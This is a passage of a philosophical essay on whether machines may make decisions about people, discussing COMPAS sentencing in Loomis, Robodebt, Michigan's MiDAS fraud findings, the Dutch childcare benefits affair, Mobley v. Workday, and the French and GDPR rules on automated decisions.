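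The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

Loomis argued on appeal that the court's use of the score had denied him due process. He said he could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treated the weights it gave to different facts as a trade secret. He also objected that the score took account of his sex, and that his sentence was based on data about a group, although Wisconsin law gave him a right to an individualised one.

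The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, such as the one recording twelve arrests, and dispute the resulting score. The court also thought that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women.

Loomis's claim to an individualised sentence is the closest to a Kantian one. According to Northpointe's own guide, the program predicts how groups behave, not what one person will do. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision could score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But it reasoned that a judge who also considers other information knows more about the defendant and can disregard the score where it doesn't fit. Wisconsin's corrections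 department expected its staff to disagree with such assessments in about one case in ten.

Loomis objected to the basis for his sentence, and the court answered that a judge, not the algorithm, had decided it. That answer works only if the judge reasons from facts about Loomis. A judge who reads the score and thinks that men like this always reoffend is still basing the sentence on a generalization about a group.

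The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe his sentence is. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether he can safely live under supervision in the community, and judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings that the weights are secret, the scores rely on group data, racial disparities are possible, the tool has had no validation study in Wisconsin, and Northpointe did not design it for sentencing. In explaining these limits, the court quoted scholars who hold, as Kant would have, that predictions should not give offenders more time than they morally deserve.

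This is hard to reconcile with the court's decision to let judges use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose two burglars deserve the same prison term, and the judge sends the low-risk one home. The other man's punishment is no more than he deserves, but his score is part of the reason he goes to prison and the first man doesn't.

The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without seeing COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence had it been imposed without the tool, so the court did not have to rule on a score that changed a sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, added that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. It can be hard for observers, and perhaps even for the judge, to tell which of the two the judge has done. Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed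 with the result, would have required judges to explain on the record how good the tool was and why it mattered in the case. She recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that the court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief.

### The accuracy of COMPAS

The evidence before the court was mixed, and all of it dates from 2016 or earlier. A common test of such a tool measures how often a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A primer for courts put COMPAS between 0.50 and 0.73. In 2007, reviewers for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same department found that its general scale met the usual standard,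 with a result of 0.70, but its violence scale did not. A 2012 New York study found the general scale 71% accurate. A 2014 study found that sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

In May 2016, two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, disputed this. According to Susienka, the company still rejected many of the criticisms in 2024, and much of the dispute depends on how one defines fairness.

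Better figures would resolve the complaints about error and bias, but Kant's rule forbids the two extra years even if the burglar would certainly have burgled again.

### From advice to decision

When the Wisconsin court ruled, judges in Kentucky had to consider an offender's risk assessment, and judges in Washington State had to if one was available. Oklahoma required an assessment to determine who was eligible for punishment in the community, which gave the tool more power than Wisconsin allowed. Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, wrote that judges in many American states would use a risk tool to help determine the length of a sentence, a use the Wisconsin court had ruled out.

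Susienka (2026) says that COMPAS has frequently become a stand-alone tool in practice, although nobody intended this. She also doubts that judges who can override a machine would often do so, because they are under pressure to conform and would lose the time the machine saves if they reconsidered every case. If she is right, some offenders already have the same complaint as someone sentenced by a machine, even though a judge signed the order.

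Still, her charge is evidence only that judges defer too much, not that courts have replaced them. The American statutes and the Wisconsin ruling all keep a judge in place, but they don't settle whether a court elsewhere now lets a program pass sentence alone. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) describes generative AI as sweeping through law, medicine and finance, but lawyers' use of chatbots to draft letters doesn't show that any court lets a program pass sentence.

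### Punishment as censure

Many philosophers think that punishment differs from other harms because it expresses blame. Lee, in *Defending a Communicative Theory of Punishment*, summarises the best-known account, Antony Duff's, as the view that punishment is a kind of secular penance, a burden that the state places on an offender to censure him for his crime. Duff hopes that the offender will see that he did wrong, repent and make amends. The trial is part of the same exchange, because it calls the accused, who is supposed to be able to reply, to answer a charge and, if the court convicts him, to answer for the crime.

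An argument against the machine follows naturally:

1. A just sentence censures the offender for what he did.
2. Only someone who can blame him can censure him.
3. A machine cannot blame anyone.
4. So a sentence that a machine fixes does not censure him, and to that extent it is only harm.

The obvious reply is that the state does the censuring and the algorithm only supplies a number. The legislature made burglary a crime, a court convicted the defendant, and a judge can pronounce the sentence in open court. A standard speeding fine also seems to express mild disapproval, even though nobody set it with the particular driver in mind.

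But the length of the sentence is part of what the state tells the burglar. By giving him three years rather than six months, it tells him how serious his burglary was. If the statute permits anything up to ten years, neither the legislature nor a judge who merely reads out the model's figure has decided how serious it was. The state has then blamed him without anyone considering how much he is to blame. It can fix this by having a judge adopt the figure as their own judgment, or by having the legislature adopt a detailed sentencing schedule.

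The exchange with the offender is harder to repair. If he says he is ashamed, a program could count his remorse as a mitigating factor, and a language model could write him a thoughtful answer. But on Duff's view he needs an answer from the community whose values he violated, and it is hard to see how he could get one if no member of that community was listening.

The argument gives a reason to treat sentencing differently from most other decisions, including killing in war, because nobody is blaming the combatant or the welfare claimant for anything. The argument also counts against judges who sentence on risk. A judge can't blame a burglar for burglaries he has not committed, so adding two years to his sentence because he might reoffend does not censure him.

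The premise about censure is disputed. In *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, Brooks (2025) identifies three problems with Andreas von Hirsch's influential version, which ties blame closely to desert and proportion. He doubts that it can guide sentencing without significant changes. Someone who thinks prisons exist to keep dangerous people off the streets will reject the premise altogether, but must then reject Kant's rule as well.

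### A judge who could stand in the dock

The philosopher John Tasioulas, whom Susienka cites in support of a right to a human decision, has argued that how a court reaches its decision can matter as well as what it decides. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, try to explain why. They accept that people can now catch some disastrous mistakes that machines miss, but expect this advantage to fade. They want a reason to keep human judges that would still hold even if machines made fewer mistakes.

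Their reason is that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be liable to face decisions of the same kind. The judge and the defendant should be able, in a meaningful sense, to change places, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call role-reversibility. It brings the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" into judging, and makes a judgement something that citizens impose on themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members might one day be on trial themselves. Because a computer will never be on trial, they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

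It is not obvious how real the possibility of changing places with the defendant has to be. A sixty-year-old judge cannot become a fifteen-year-old defendant in a juvenile court, and a well-off judge is very unlikely to steal food. If living under the same criminal law is enough, the judge qualifies and the machine does not. But then her own chance of being sentenced may be too remote to affect how she thinks about the defendant.

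The idea applies surprisingly well to war, where a soldier who shoots at the enemy can usually expect return fire. An autonomous weapon faces no such risk, but a drone pilot on another continent also faces very little. An appeal to democracy also does not explain what enemy soldiers owe each other, since they do not govern themselves together.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because it serves certain substantive ends. It may be necessary while judges are people but unnecessary once they are machines, if the machines can achieve those ends in another way. One might suggest, for instance, that legislators who adopt a sentencing model have a reason to be careful because they know it could one day sentence them. But they would be thinking about offenders in general, and Brennan-Marquez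 and Henderson wanted the thought to arise in judging a particular defendant.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later argued that role-reversibility also makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A program could shorten some sentences, but releasing every twentieth burglar would be a lottery, and releasing every burglar with a sick child would be applying a rule. They may well be right that neither is mercy. But Kant offers their argument little support. He called the right to grant clemency the most slippery of all a sovereign's rights, and his law of retribution does not allow a court to let a guilty man off part of the punishment he deserves.

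### The case for a sentencing algorithm

Vincent Chiao defends sentencing by algorithm on grounds of proportionality, which retributivists favour. In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), he points out that the law requires judges to make the punishment proportionate to the crime, but often leaves each judge to decide what that means, which risks arbitrariness and bias. He considers an algorithm that would predict what sentence a judge in the same jurisdiction would consider proportionate. It would not predict whether the offender will commit another crime, so Kant's rule doesn't obviously count against it.

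Chiao argues that such an algorithm need not undermine justice in individual cases. He also thinks it is compatible with particularism, the view that moral judgement responds to the details of each case and cannot be reduced to general principles. Learned models suit that view, since nobody writes out their rules. He finds the algorithm attractive even though people are unsure what punishment is for.

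In a later essay, Chiao asks people to compare computers with existing courts, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book, accepts that a modest improvement is worth having, but argues that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing the ideal it is meant to approach.

In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg raises a related difficulty for retributivists who hope that algorithms will make judges more consistent. If disparity is unfair because some offenders get disproportionate sentences, making sentences more uniform does not always make them fairer. Suppose two burglars each deserve three years, but one judge gives three and another gives five. If an algorithm leads both judges to give five, the disparity disappears, but the burglar who would have got the sentence he deserved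 now gets two years too many. If both burglars get four years, the total excess is still two years, only divided equally, and a retributivist has no clear reason to prefer this to the original sentences.

Chiao's algorithm also depends on the judges it imitates. If a state used it for every burglary, after twenty years the algorithm would be predicting the opinions of retired judges, with no new sentences from human judges to correct it. The state could avoid this by having judges decide a sample of cases themselves, but offenders outside the sample might then object that they did not get a judge too.

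In practice, a judge would probably still be involved in every case. A program can take mitigating circumstances into account, but someone has to establish, for example, that the burglar acted under threat or went back the next day to return what he took. A judge might spend a day listening to him, and the program would then only set the length of the sentence. This burglar would have less to complain about than one whom no judge considered, though he would still have the same complaint as a man whose judge must impose a mandatory minimum.

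## Benefits and jobs refused by machine

American judges who look at a risk score still pass the sentence themselves. Some welfare agencies have let a computer system decide, before any official looked at the file, that someone owed the state money or had committed fraud. The best-known of these systems went badly wrong, so the people they harmed differ from the claimant whose application the computer correctly refused. But those people had several complaints, and we can ask which would have remained if the results had been right.

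Someone who gets a false demand for money can complain that she doesn't owe it, that the agency gave her no real chance to answer before it acted, or that no person decided she owed it. Only the last complaint is about who or what made the decision. It is separate from the complaint about not being heard, because an agency could hear her out and then let a computer decide, or have an official decide without hearing her.

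### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that it relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits in Australia generally depend on the recipient's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme divided her income for the whole tax year evenly across the fortnights. It then based a debt on the difference between this average and the income she had reported while on benefit, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

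Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first thirteen fortnights of the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other thirteen. While on the benefit, she truthfully reports no income each fortnight. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26 and shows earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

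| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |

The scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on benefit and owed A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

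Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Many people on benefits don't, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. Her findings, which the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes, describe the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" and say it "made many people feel like criminals".

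The government settled a class action in 2020. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the compensation at A$112 million for 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each, on top of more than A$720 million for debts the government had unlawfully claimed. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the victims went back to court and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A court approved this in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion. The compensation is for about 125,000 people, and AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government plans to exempt it from tax and income tests. Holmes had not recommended a compensation scheme because, SBS News reports, she thought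 one would be too complex and wanted higher welfare payments instead.

Suppose the scheme had used each person's real fortnightly earnings and sent demands only to people who had been overpaid. A woman who gets a demand then owes the money. She can still say that no official considered whether to ask her for it, but most of what she could want from an official is a different result, such as more time to pay. Otherwise she is in the same position as the claimant, and her objection to a machine deciding is about as weak.

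The real Robodebt scheme also involved human decisions. Officials developed it, and a minister put it forward as a budget measure. People had adopted its simple averaging rule, and a clerk applying that rule with a pocket calculator would have produced the same false debts. Robodebt therefore meets the standard that somebody must adopt the ground on which a person is treated. That standard is too weak, because the ground must also be a good one.

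Some recipients did get a human decision. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled against averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was still running. The tribunal was right, but the agency kept sending the same kind of demand to other people. Huq warned that those who appeal are often not those with the best cases. Under Robodebt, even people who never appealed had a good case, and other people's successful appeals did not help them.

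### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), that both calculated debts and found people guilty of fraud. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they stopped claiming benefits. Some mismatches arose because the system spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt on a smaller scale. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

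When the agency later checked 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made by itself, it reversed 93% of them. By the end of a longer review in 2017, it had reversed about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% of some 22,600 findings involving staff. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but involving staff seems to have helped, although the agency was still wrong in almost half of those cases.

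On review, the agency upheld the fraud finding against the remaining 6,000 or so people it had accused by computer alone. Suppose one of them deliberately hid a month's wages, and the penalty is no more than he deserves. He can't complain that the finding was false. But fraud requires intent, so the agency declared him dishonest before anyone there had concluded that he was. The system had detected only that two figures didn't match and that a form hadn't been returned.

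The man with the hidden wages has a stronger complaint than the Australian woman who really owes money, because an office can demand repayment without blaming anyone. Duff's view of punishment as censure therefore applies to some decisions by benefits offices too. The man has much the same complaint as the burglar whose sentence a model set, even though he will not go to prison and no court was involved in his case.

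The litigation was mostly about hearings. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had taken their money without due process because it gave them no proper notice and no chance to answer. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million later that year. In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that agency officials were not immune from a similar claim. The due process argument would have been just as good if clerks had made the same findings of fraud after sending the same questionnaires to the same abandoned accounts, so claimants did not need to show that a computer ought not to make such findings.

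### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The officials could see that a parent's score was high, but not why.

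The check could ruin a family. If a parent had left out a document or could not show that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. They believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until 2019.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. In December of that year, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also the parliament that had passed such a harsh law and the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned in January 2021.

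This case is difficult for the view that a human decider secures respect. Officials reclaimed the money and judges reviewed their decisions, yet the parents fared no better than the Australians who got a demand from a computer. The case resembles the mandatory minimum sentence more than the autonomous weapon, because the people in charge believed they had no discretion.

Without the bias and the harshness, little of the objection remains. Suppose a fair model picks a mother's file, and an official finds that she received €500 too much and asks for it back. The model singled her out only for a check, and a random draw might have picked her too. She would have a better complaint if the high score made the official suspicious, because he would then be treating her as a likely cheat for a reason nobody in the office knew. Similarly, the firm whose screening tool was dropping people without degrees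 was rejecting them for a reason nobody there knew. This can happen even when a person signs every decision.

### Granting a claim by machine

All of these cases concern decisions against people. Suppose the program at the benefits office correctly grants one woman's claim and correctly refuses another's, and no official reads either file. If the office disrespected the second woman because nobody there considered her, it disrespected the first woman in the same way, since recognition respect doesn't depend on the outcome. But hardly anyone would think the office disrespected the first woman.

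A Kantian could accept the conclusion and say that the first woman was wronged but has no reason to mind. A clerk who secretly reads her letters and finds nothing of interest likewise wrongs her, even though she loses nothing. But then the second woman's complaint seems minor too, because anything she can complain about that the first woman can't must come from the refusal, which we are assuming was correct.

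Both women sent the same form to the same office, and they had agreed to the same thing before the result came. This counts against a reply he might make, that the first woman consented because she asked for money and got it.

A more promising reply is that only decisions against a person need justifying to her. A state owes a woman an explanation if it refuses her a benefit, but not if it pays her what she asked for. This is plausible, and it fits Rubel and colleagues' test of whether she could reasonably endorse the practice. But it turns the Kantian objection into a demand for justification. The state could meet that demand even if a machine made the decision, by publishing the rule and having an official explain, when she asks, how the rule applied to her.

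Limiting the objection to refusals also makes it hard to say what the machine may not do. The same check leads to either a grant or a refusal, and nobody knows which until the program has compared the claim with the conditions. An office could avoid this problem by letting the program grant claims and pass all the others to an official. Where most claims succeed, the official would have few to review. But he would then see only people whom the program had not approved, and he might come to expect their claims to fail, much as a high score may have prejudiced the Dutch officials.

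Some favourable decisions do seem to need a person to make them. Suppose a program acquits a man of burglary after hearing the evidence. He may have wanted a jury to say that it believed him. Or suppose an army's software awards a soldier a medal for courage on the basis of sensor data, and no officer has read the account of what she did. She might reasonably feel that nobody had honoured her. The only thing either of them missed was having a person make the judgement. An acquittal and a medal, like a finding of fraud, assess what a person did, whereas granting a benefit to someone who meets the conditions does not.

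Whether a favourable outcome removes the objection to a machine's decision seems to depend on the kind of decision. When the machine only checks whether someone meets set conditions, as with a welfare claim, people object to refusals but accept approvals, which suggests that they mind the loss more than the fact that a machine decided. When it judges someone's conduct, they can object whatever it decides. Anyone who extends the Kantian objection to welfare therefore has to explain why a claimant's complaint would disappear if her claim were approved. This problem doesn't arise for an offender, because the objector can accept that a machine's acquittal would also lack something.

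The weapon raises the same problem. Suppose it examines ten men and fires at one of them. If it is wrong to leave a man's life to a machine's decision, the officer has also wronged the other nine, though they are unharmed and may never find out. Many critics of autonomous weapons would probably accept this, but they would then need to explain why the woman whose claim was granted has no complaint at all. The obvious answer is that she had much less at stake. That may be right, but then the objection depends partly on how much is at stake, even for people who lose nothing.

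### The dehumanisation of hiring

Employers make favourable and unfavourable decisions together, because hiring one person means rejecting the others. In *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, Fritts and Cabrera (2021) argue against automating these decisions on grounds other than bias. They start from a survey of human resources professionals, whose most common worry, they report, was that hiring algorithms would "dehumanize" the process. Here the word means taking the human element out of hiring, not treating applicants as less than human, which is the sense Stop Killer Robots had in mind.

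Fritts and Cabrera start from the relationship an employer has with its employees and job applicants. They hold that this fits the stakeholder theory of business, on which a company has obligations to everyone its activities affect, not only its shareholders. They say human recruiters have different values from those built into recruitment algorithms, so replacing the recruiters brings artificial values into hiring, which may damage the relationships.

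To explain what is artificial about these values, they draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that Twitter turns conversation into a game. People talk for many reasons, such as to inform, comfort or work something out, but Twitter keeps score in likes and followers, and users begin to talk for the score. Something similar could happen at a firm. A recruiter might care whether a candidate would be patient with a new colleague, or whether she deserves a first chance, without being able to say exactly how much each matters. If the firm buys a tool that rates "fit" out of a hundred, its managers may come to think that a high rating is what they wanted all along.

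This last worry is about the basis for the decision. A recruiter who scores applications by counting keywords has adopted the same artificial values, and a rejected applicant could make the same objection to him. A firm might also build a tool around better values than its recruiters have, if those recruiters tend to favour people who went to their own universities.

The point about relationships does concern the decider, but it applies best to the person who gets the job. She will work at the firm for years and might like to know that somebody there wanted her. Someone usually interviews her before she starts, so she loses little if a tool read her application first. The rejected applicant may lose more, because the tool's decision is her only contact with the firm, but that contact would have been slight even if a person had decided. Fritts and Cabrera accept that the problem might be reduced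 and that employers may face difficult trade-offs, so they are not defending dignity in Kant's sense, which cannot be traded for anything else.

### No claim to a particular job

An employer can reply that it owes nobody a particular job. An ordinary private firm could cancel the vacancy, give the post to the owner's niece or draw lots among the qualified candidates, and no candidate could claim that the job was theirs. If the firm may reject an applicant without any reason, it is hard to see why a person must make the decision.

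Someone can have no right to a thing and still have a claim about how others decide whether to give it to her. No applicant has a right to the job, for example, but every applicant has a right that the firm not reject her because of her race. That right concerns the reason for the decision. A similar right concerning who or what makes the decision would need its own support, and perhaps the invitation to apply provides some. A firm that asks people to spend an evening describing their experience suggests that somebody will read what they write. If it says at the start that software does the first selection, they can't complain that it misled them.

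Another answer to the employer is that one tool may screen applicants for many firms. Suppose a candidate has a one-in-five chance of getting past any given recruiter. If she applies to ten firms whose recruiters judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. If the firms instead share a tool that also has a one-in-five chance of passing her but gives her the same result every time, the chance of ten rejections is 80%. Each firm can still truthfully say that it did not owe her a job. But the shared tool has kept her out of all ten, although no firm decided on that outcome and the firms may not even know about it.

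The applicant's case then begins to resemble the life-changing decisions that Susienka had in mind. She also comes closer to losing access to work in general, which might fall under the prohibition that Orwat and colleagues suggest.

Yet a single human recruiter who screened for all ten firms would do her the same harm. The objection is to one judgement counting at every firm, not strictly to machines, and the firms could meet it by using ten different tools. But software can apply one judgement across far more of the job market than any recruiter could. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Workday, whose human resources software many large employers use, processed almost a million applications a day in 2024.

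### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he is an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His remaining claims are of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it.

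Workday argued that it only sells software and so is not an employer under the discrimination laws. In July 2024 Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday may be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the traditional task of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. She relied on the allegation that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". A Kantian could likewise distinguish a program that carries out a person's decision from one that makes its own.

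At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells unsuspecting employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know this to be accused of intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, it seemed to Lin that no one would be liable. This is a legal version of the complaint that nobody decided, although in her example the vendor did decide. If the tool had learned the pattern from past hiring and the vendor hadn't noticed, there would be no intention for a court to find.

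Lin refused to draw what she called an "artificial distinction" between human and software deciders. An employer delegates the same function whether it hands hiring to an outside person or to a program, and discrimination law applies in both cases. This helps applicants who object to the ground on which they were rejected. It gives them no claim to a human decider, because on her reasoning it makes no legal difference whether a person or a program decides.

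In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive reports that early in 2026 she held that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that in her latest ruling on the substance of the claims, on 22 June 2026, she let claims under California law go forward because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She held that Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. She also struck out one plaintiff's new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable for screening its own staff.

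In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they contend that Workday's tools use historical hiring data and apply a common screening logic across employers. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), asked Lin to dissolve the group of 15,000. Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions. If so, the candidate with ten applications faces something closer to ten recruiters than to one. Lin is due to hear both motions in March 2027, so no court has yet found that the tools share a common logic or that they discriminate.

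*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report by the small outlet Bot Mutiny that quotes the filings, adds that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". An employer that never looked at the applications might also say that it made none of those decisions. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

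If that is true, applicants can't tell from a rejection who or what rejected them. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, suggest there have been few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know that employers use AI. Mobley's case is about discrimination, so if Workday showed that its tools treat every group alike, he would lose, even if nobody had read any of his hundred applications.

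## The right to a human decision in data protection law

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions that a computer makes alone. If Derek Mobley had applied for his hundred jobs in Germany or France, he could have complained that no person read his applications, even if the software treated every group alike. European law therefore already applies something like the objection to the decider to firms and public offices. Whether it is the *Kantian* objection depends on why legislators wanted the rule, and they gave several reasons.

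### From the French Act to the GDPR

The rule began with a French scandal in 1974, when the press revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on each citizen through a single number. The government appointed the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) ("computing and liberties"), which looked for people whose freedom computers had already restricted and found few. It worried more that officials would come to find it convenient to cite computers' results, because people thought computers never made mistakes. It also worried that a computer sorts people into categories and cannot recognize when its reasoning has led to an absurd result.

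The commission accepted that officials could use a computer to prepare a decision, provided they then exercised their own judgement. But it said that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a computer would be an abdication (*démission*). It made an exception for decisions that had to be automatic anyway, and it thought payroll files harmless because they apply precise rules to objective facts. A welfare claimant whose program checks fixed conditions seems more like someone on a payroll than like an offender being sentenced.

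Parliament passed the law in December 1977, though lawyers know it as the Act of 1978. Article 2 of the final text, printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing a decision that assesses human conduct on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Public bodies and private firms may use such processing in these decisions, but not as the only basis.

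In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) reads the rule for courts as a ban on decision support too. On that reading, French law had banned what the Wisconsin court allowed almost forty years later in Eric Loomis's case. The French legislators were reacting to reports of "crime coefficients" in the United States. Their article covered only decisions that assess conduct, so it applied to a machine that calculated a sentence but probably not to a program that checked a benefit claim against the conditions in a statute.

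Djeffal found the reasons for the French Act in a 1977 Senate report. The senators feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", although they admitted that human decisions might be "fallible". They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where somebody has to interpret the law. Neither fear depends on the computer making mistakes, so the Act contains an objection to the computer as decider.

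The European Commission gave somewhat different reasons when it proposed an EU-wide rule in 1990. It argued that a person would lose any influence over a decision if institutions based it on his "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a machine's result looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight and abdicate his responsibilities. The first argument is about being heard, and an office could meet that concern by letting the claimant state her case to a program that then decided. The second is partly about mistakes, though the point about abdication is close to Saxon's view that people who hand over such decisions degrade themselves.

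According to Djeffal, the Commission first wanted a general prohibition and at one stage ruled out consent as an exception. The European Parliament added exceptions, together with a right to challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable decision. The 1995 Directive covered automated evaluations of, for example, a person's work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. A firm could use such an evaluation in making a contract if it granted the person's request. Otherwise it had to provide safeguards, such as a chance for the person to put their point of view. The drafters evidently thought, as most people do, that people have little to complain about when a machine grants their application.

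The EU replaced the Directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR drops the condition that a decision must evaluate personal aspects, though lawyers disagree about whether to read it back in. Without that condition, Article 22 restricts decisions because they seriously affect a person, whereas the French Act restricted decisions that judged what a person had done. The GDPR's preamble justifies safeguards mainly by the risk of errors and discrimination, and doesn't mention dignity in that passage.

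### The terms of Article 22

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on her.

Under guidelines that European regulators issued in 2018, a decision still counts as based "solely" on automated processing if a firm just has someone approve whatever the computer proposes. The human being must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. An official who meets these conditions counts even if he is bored or hostile, because the test doesn't cover his attitude. Article 22 can therefore give the claimant a human decider, but it cannot ensure that he shows her recognition respect.

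A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, and the regulators' examples include the refusal of child benefit or housing benefit. The preamble's examples of similarly significant effects include the automatic refusal of online credit, and recruitment without human intervention. The article therefore covers both the claimant and the applicant. Djeffal reports that commentators disagree about whether a favourable decision can be significant in this sense. Some say that only harmful decisions can, in which case the woman whose benefit the program granted would again have no complaint.

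A computer may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The regulators illustrate the contract exception with an employer who gets tens of thousands of applications for a vacancy and cannot practically sift them without automation. An applicant may then lose her right to a human decision because so many other people applied, which would be strange if that right protects her dignity.

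Legislation matters more to the claimant. Since 2017, German law has let public authorities fully automate a decision if a statute permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for assessment. This roughly matches Saxon's distinction between mechanical conditions and those that call for judgement.

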